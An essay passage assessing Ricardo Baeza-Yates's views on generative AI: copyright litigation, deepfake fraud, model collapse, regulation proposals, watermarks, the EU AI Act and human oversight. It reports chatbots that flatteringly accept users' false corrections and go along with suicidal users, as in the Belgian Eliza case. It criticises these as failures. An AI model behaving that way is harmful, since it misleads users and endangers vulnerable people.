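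To train a model, a company copies articles onto its own computers, whether or not the model ever repeats them. A court could rule that this copying is fair use and still find that a particular answer infringes copyright.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its suit is now grouped with similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides have asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled by then. The US government has sided with the companies on training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

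OpenAI relies on two 2025 rulings in cases that authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. Both judges accepted that training on books can be fair use. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the pirated copies the company had kept, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim. Baeza-Yates also mentioned Getty Images, which had less success against the image company Stability AI. Getty dropped its complaint about training, and in November 2025 the English High Court rejected most of the rest of its case.

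The Times case may not settle his point about recited articles, because the news publishers' own motion covers only training. In the lawsuit, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the company's brief. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

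That is about one in 830,000, so Baeza-Yates's "sometimes" means very rarely. But most conversations have nothing to do with the news, and the rate among people who ask for a particular article could be far higher. A count of verbatim passages could also miss the near-copies he describes. Even at one in 830,000, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,200 verbatim copies daily.

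### The "end of digital truth"

In his 2023 article, Baeza-Yates warned that people would soon be unable to tell real images and video from fake ones. He reprinted fake pictures of the Pope in fashionable clothes and of Donald Trump under arrest. He wrote that anyone could now make a video of a person saying anything in that person's voice, and that this would be "the end of digital truth" as we know it and possibly a severe blow to democracy.

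At SEO Week he illustrated this with a fraud in Hong Kong. By his account, an employee transferred $25 million after the chief financial officer told him to on a video call. Everyone else on the call was fake. Baeza-Yates imagined that the victim noticed something odd and blamed the connection, and he advised the audience to treat an apparent internet problem as a possible sign of a fake.

Looking for glitches is a poor test because better fakes will have fewer of them. The employee could have hung up and called the finance chief on a number he already had, which would work however good the fake was. People have always had to treat written messages this way, since anyone can sign a letter with another person's name. Video is becoming only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for it. That is a serious loss, but "the end of digital truth" overstates it.

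It will hurt unknown witnesses with phones much more than broadcasters, which can put their reputation behind a recording. Baeza-Yates said that during the Arab Spring people abroad could watch videos of what was really happening, and that this is no longer possible. People can still watch such videos, but a government can now dismiss a genuine one as a fake, and viewers have less reason to believe the witness.

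His claim about elections is harder to assess. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that 2024, with elections in more than a hundred countries, was "the year of disinformation", and that disinformation had a much greater effect than people think, but he did not say how great. Showing an effect would require evidence that voters who saw false stories voted differently from otherwise similar voters who did not. The number of fakes in circulation cannot show this, because people who seek out false stories about a candidate often dislike that candidate already.

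He supported the claim with a remark by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that the people easiest to manipulate are those who believe they cannot be manipulated. That may be true, but it lets him count people's denials as evidence for his view. The claim also covers every kind of disinformation, including false captions on real photographs, which need no AI. Even if he is right about 2024, generative AI may have had little to do with it.

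### Models that learn from their own output

In the same 2023 article, Baeza-Yates predicted that most of the web's content would eventually come from machines. Developers would struggle to tell which text people had written, so the technology would learn from itself and become "less and less human".

He described a small version of this in 2018. Suppose a photo website suggests tags based on the ones people gave other photos. Users start picking from the suggestions and stop inventing their own, so the program no longer gets the human data it needs to improve.

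Researchers call the corresponding problem in generative AI "model collapse". Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain Chilean custom. A model learns that frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents, and developers train the next model on nothing else. The chance that none of the new documents mentions the custom is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. If that happens, the next model has no way to learn about it. Something that one document in 100 mentions is almost certain to survive, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is only about 0.00004. So rare things disappear first, and they include much of what Baeza-Yates wants to protect from cultural colonisation.

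The calculation assumes that developers throw away the human documents each time. If they keep those documents and add the generated ones, the custom remains in the data but makes up a smaller share. Generated text can even improve a model if something reliable filters it, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

The strongest models have clearly not collapsed. Those of 2026 can prove theorems far beyond the models of 2023, even though the web has been filling with generated text since then. But progress in mathematics does not show whether models are losing rare customs and idioms. Le Jeune and colleagues found that a quarter of the harmful associations in their stories appeared in at least half of the models. They suspect that developers use similar data and training methods. Models that learned from each other's output would probably share associations in this way, but so would models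 that learned from the same human web.

### Mental health

Baeza-Yates told Martínez and Gutiérrez that mental health and disinformation were perhaps the two most important harms. He returns to the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot persona called Eliza. He calls the underlying model "ChatJ", but it was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. The man left a wife and two children. His wife found the saved conversations, and Baeza-Yates wrote that the last one clearly helped him to make the decision. Belgian newspapers reported the case in March 2023, and the next day 50 Belgian scientists and other public figures called for regulation in an open letter.

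Nobody can know whether the man would have lived without the chatbot, and Baeza-Yates told the SEO Week audience that the man was already ill. But a chatbot that goes along with a user's suicidal thoughts has failed badly, whether or not it caused the death. The failure fits a pattern Baeza-Yates had noticed in harmless conversations, when ChatGPT apologised and accepted his false corrections. Such agreement does little damage when a user is wrong about a capital city, but it can do a great deal when the user is in despair.

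He contrasted this with the case of a teenager in Florida who, by his account, told a chatbot about his plan the night before he died. Baeza-Yates said the chatbot did nothing because it has no autonomy or agency. That explanation excuses its developer too easily. A smoke alarm has no agency either, and people still expect it to go off. A company can build software that recognises many such messages, stops the role-play and directs the user to a person who can help.

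## What rules does he propose for generative AI?

Baeza-Yates wants companies to answer for such failures. Near the end of his 2023 article, written weeks after the Belgian man's death became public, he listed ten demands for all applications, whether or not they use AI. He offered them as stopgaps because laws take time and differ from country to country.

### The ten demands

- Before release, developers would analyse the product's effect on human rights and get their team's competence certified. They would also analyse its security and privacy, and test it extensively.
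- In collecting training data, they would respect intellectual property and commercial ethics.
- The output would contain no discrimination of any kind, would be true and accurate, and would carry a watermark.
- After release, users would have a way to complain but could not be anonymous, and companies could not use their terms of use to escape liability.

Seven of the demands come at least partly from draft rules that China's internet regulator published in April 2023. The draft rules are the only source he cites for the demands on intellectual property, accuracy and anonymity. A translation from Stanford University, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows that he kept close to the Chinese wording. The article's note numbers do not match its reference list, but the content of the sources shows which ones he means.

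Baeza-Yates's demands on competence, discrimination, security and complaints draw on a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022), with Baeza-Yates and Matthews as lead authors, sets out nine principles. He says he promoted the first, "legitimacy and competency", which requires designers to have the authority to build a system, expertise in the field where people will use it, and a scientific basis for it. A program that infers personality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement, however well built, because it lacks a scientific basis.

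He cites a policy brief by AI researchers for his proposals to require extensive testing and to ban escaping liability. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises the brief.

He left out the Chinese draft's most political clause, which required output to reflect "Socialist Core Values". He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that China had acted early because it understood that disinformation endangers any form of government, and that Chile should study the rules and copy what is useful. But the clause he omitted also bans both "false information" and subversion of state power. Someone has to decide what is true in order to enforce a duty to be truthful, and the state makes that decision in China.

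### Can a rule require the truth?

No developer can guarantee that a system which estimates likely words will always produce true statements. Much of what people ask for, such as a bedtime story, isn't meant to be true anyway. Within three months, even China's government dropped its draft requirement that all output be true and accurate. The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), instead require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, though they still forbid "false and harmful information" that the law prohibits.

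In *Responsible AI*, slides for a lecture in Vienna, Baeza-Yates (2023) argued that the impact of errors matters more than accuracy, and that developers should make a model output "I don't know" when it is uncertain. In the ACM statement, Baeza-Yates and Matthews asked that systems indicate their confidence in each output and that people step in when that confidence is low.

These ideas fit together. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, an error costs as much as a right answer earns, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If an error costs *c* times as much as a right answer earns, and *p* is the chance of being right, answering is better than declining only when

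*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If an error does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might with a drug dose, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. A regulator could choose *c* for each field and test whether a product declines to answer when it should. The test only works if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Developers could at least partly meet such a rule, since some models from autumn 2026 already decline far more readily than others.

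The demand for no discrimination has the same fault. All 23 models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested produced harmful stereotypes, so strict enforcement would take them all off the market. The Chinese draft mostly required measures to prevent discrimination, which a company can take. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that, because fairness depends on context, nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system used in every context, but regulators can prescribe what its providers and deployers must do.

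It can be hard even to agree on whether a system discriminates. One of Baeza-Yates's usual examples is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Don't Humanize AI!*, a report on the Vienna lecture, Aichinger-Fankhauser (2023) wrote that the software's inherent racial bias can tremendously affect judges' decisions. But Baeza-Yates had noted on his slide that later research disproved the best-known figure for that bias, a ratio of two to one.

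He also asked the audience whether a biased algorithm is better than a "noisy" judge, whose decisions vary for no good reason. He cited a study of almost 760,000 New York cases, in which following a program's predictions could have cut jailing by 41.9% without raising the crime rate. A ban on any discrimination would rule out the program and leave the decisions to the judge, who may be biased as well as noisy.

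### Watermarks and real names

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common method, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then slightly favours green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If *g* of the *n* words are green, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

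Ordinary text scores about 0. If 140 of 200 words are green, the score is 5.7, and far fewer than one in a million ordinary texts would score that high. If someone paraphrases the passage and only half the words keep their original colours, about 120 will be green and the score drops to 2.8. Two or three in 1,000 ordinary texts score that high, so a university that relied on such a score would accuse innocent students.

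Watermarks in images can survive cropping and compression, but running the image through another model can remove them. People can also download a model and run it without a watermark. Programs that try to detect machine-made text without relying on watermarks are no substitute. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* quotes a 2023 assessment that no available detector was dependable enough to be the sole basis for decisions about people's lives and careers.

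A watermark can show that something came from a machine, but a missing watermark doesn't rule that out. Watermarks are still useful because most people don't bother to remove them. Developers could also use them to keep their own models' output out of the next model's training data, which would help with the loop that Baeza-Yates fears.

His ban on anonymity is the worst of the ten. It would make fraudsters easier to trace, but a careful one would use a stolen identity or a downloaded model. Ordinary users ask chatbots about debts, pregnancies, violent partners and suicidal thoughts, and some would stop asking if their name were attached. Baeza-Yates mentions in the same article that ChatGPT had recently violated the privacy of its users' conversations, after a bug exposed their histories. Such a leak would do much more damage if real names were attached.

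The Chinese draft required users to give their real identity. The final version has no such article, but it rests on a cybersecurity law with its own identity requirements, so Chinese users are still not anonymous. If the aim is to keep children away, a third party could confirm a user's age without telling the chatbot company who the user is.

### Testing and liability

In *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, Baeza-Yates (2023) suggested modeling AI testing on the drug trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. A drug company first gives a new drug to a few people to look for dangerous effects, then to more people to see whether it works, and then to a large group to compare it with existing treatment. Each phase must go well before the next begins.

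Such a test can catch common faults but not rare ones. If a harmful answer occurs at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* test conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, testers need about 3/*r* conversations with no harmful answers. For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million conversations. A chatbot that passed could still give 1,000 harmful answers a day if it had a billion conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which Baeza-Yates says is much harder to predict than use in a laboratory.

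Regulators also approve a drug for particular illnesses, and it stays the same after approval, while companies change their models every few months and sell them for almost everything. An FDA for chatbots would have to decide which changes need a new trial, and probably approve each model only for stated uses. That would be slow, but it seems reasonable for a product that gives medical advice.

Testing will miss some faults, so it matters who is liable for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) examined the terms of service of five major developers, and all five disclaimed any warranty. A small European company that builds on one of these models may have to meet safety standards without any enforceable promise from the developer about the model's quality. Baeza-Yates's demand about terms of use is one of his strongest because small buyers can't exert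 the customer pressure that should, in theory, make developers offer such a promise.

### Three objections to the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, requires transparency in others and leaves the rest alone. It became law in August 2024. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, which could delay those for hiring until as late as December 2027.

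Baeza-Yates objects that the Act regulates the use of a technology, when the law should regulate problems, whatever technology causes them. Otherwise, he argues, legislators will have to write new laws for blockchain, quantum computing and each later technology, and keep them all consistent. In the interview with Graells-Garrido, he advised Chile to regulate by area, such as health or education, rather than copy the EU.

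He exaggerated when he told the Complexity Science Hub that this would be the first time anyone regulated the use of a technology, because governments have already done so with cars, drones and nuclear reactors. But *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports the principle. It recommends that rules target use cases and impact, and that legislators use technical criteria sparingly.

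Defenders of the Act can reply that its high-risk list already consists mostly of uses. The objection applies better to its rules for general-purpose models, under which a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. But those rules are the hardest to replace with rules for each sector, because the same model is used in every sector. The chatbot in the Belgian case provided company rather than treatment, so a health regulator might have had no authority over it. The brief from which Baeza-Yates took two of his demands argued that the Act had to cover general-purpose models.

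He also objects that the Act leaves out software that doesn't use AI. His example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. It wrongly showed that money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers. The example supports his point well, because the managers would have suffered just as much if the faulty program had used machine learning. A law that covers only AI also gives companies a reason to claim that their product isn't AI.

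Other European laws fill part of this gap. The EU's data protection law gives people rights over significant, fully automated decisions, with or without AI. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats all software as a product and stops producers from using a contract to exclude liability to people they injure. The directive also partly meets his demand about terms of use.

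His remaining objection is that risk is continuous, so the Act's classes "do not really exist" and their boundaries are arbitrary. He compares them to racial categories, which divide a continuous range of skin colours. But laws often divide continuous quantities, such as driving speed, because people need to know which rules apply to them, and this does not imply that cases just either side of a boundary differ in kind.

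Baeza-Yates accepts such lines elsewhere. He praised Australia's law against social media for children under 16, which sets an age limit and also regulates the use of a technology. The FDA, which he uses as a model, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In the ACM statement, Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommended "impact tiers", with more transparency for systems that affect people more.

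His warning that companies would have a conflict of interest in assessing their own risk is better founded. An arbitrary line between risk levels does little harm if an outsider decides which side a product falls on, but under the Act a company can often decide for itself that a product in a listed field isn't high-risk, as long as it documents why.

### Humans "in charge"

Jeanna Matthews, his co-author on the 2022 statement, takes the opposite view of risk classes. In June 2023 the ACM published principles for generative AI, which she wrote with Ravi Jain and Alejandro Saucedo. They adapted four of the 2022 principles and added four: limits on deployment and use, ownership, control of personal data, and correctability. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Matthews said that regulators could avoid harming innovation by concentrating on the systems most likely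 to do severe damage. That is the best argument for classes, even rough ones, because a regulator with limited staff has to choose which systems to address first.

The 2023 principles also require a "human in the loop" for high-risk systems. Baeza-Yates would rather put people in charge and leave "the computers in the loop". For example, a bank employee who approves 300 automated loan decisions a day is in the loop, but has no time to examine them and will probably accept whatever the program recommends. To be in charge, the employee would need the time and information to disagree, and the authority to overrule the program or have it switched off.

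He never states these conditions as an explicit rule, though parts of the ACM statement come close. Under the statement, organisations are responsible for the decisions their algorithms make, even those nobody can explain, and should document the circumstances in which they would suspend a system after a problem.

### The pause letter and AGI

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. More than 26,000 people had signed the letter by mid-April. Baeza-Yates thought it was based on exaggerated future dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He granted that it had drawn the public's attention.

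He doubts that AGI is a sensible goal. The notes to AIhub's *Rights, trust and ethical choice* (2022), a podcast episode recorded before ChatGPT's release, list "questioning people's intent to create AGI" among his topics. He told the Complexity Science Hub that technology should complement people, not compete with them, and he liked the sociologist Helga Nowotny's suggestion to call the field "machine usefulness".

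People can share that preference and still worry about the companies that don't. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI helps build better AI. The signatories work for the companies they want to slow down. Since the mathematical results of 2026, such development is much harder to dismiss as a distant fantasy than it was in 2023, although the results don't show how dangerous it would be.

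Baeza-Yates also agrees with the letter-writers more than he seems to. If every new model had to pass phased trials like those for drugs, companies would release models far more slowly, with delays much longer than six months.

### Why "responsible", and his advice on agents

Baeza-Yates rejects the terms "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". He argues that ethics is a human trait, so a machine cannot have it. Calling AI "trustworthy", in his view, puts the burden on users to trust something that doesn't always work. He says an airline advertising "trustworthy aviation" a century ago should have worried its passengers, because nobody needs to add that word to something that works. He admits that responsibility is a human trait too, but the law already extends it to institutions, so somebody can be held responsible.

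He is right about where the burden belongs, but the name "responsible AI" doesn't make that very clear. It has the same grammar as "ethical AI", and a newcomer could easily take it to mean that the AI is responsible. At the Vienna lecture the dean, Gerti Kappel, put it more clearly when she said "we should talk about responsible humans". "Trustworthy" can also mean that there is good evidence for trusting something, which his demands for testing and certification would supply.

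He still held this view in February 2026. His slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, *Responsible AI & AI Governance* (Baeza-Yates, 2026), set out tools for every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to any harm it causes. The tools include risk and impact assessments, audits, testing and monitoring. He had added to his 2023 version the four new principles from the ACM's 2023 text and "sandboxes", controlled settings in which a company can try out a product before general release.

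He also presented figures for recorded AI incidents, with 2,410 in the United States, 617 in Britain and 303 in India. India has about twenty times as many people as Britain, so the figures probably reflect whose incidents get recorded more than where AI does most harm. They are a good argument for his demand for complaint channels, since harm that nobody records cannot lead to a correction.

Baeza-Yates warns against using autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions, in fields such as justice and recruitment, according to daily.dev's summary of an interview on the blog of the software company Softbinator. In these fields, he says, the data represent reality badly and people should judge the complex cases. He tells developers to assess risks and impact, study AI ethics in depth, and form teams from several disciplines.

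He also warns that agents can amplify bias from one action to the next. Suppose an agent recruits staff in four steps: it searches for candidates, screens their applications, scores their interviews and draws up a shortlist. At each step, members of one group are 90% as likely to get through as everyone else. Over the four steps their relative chance falls to

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. An auditor who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong, while the agent as a whole fell well short.
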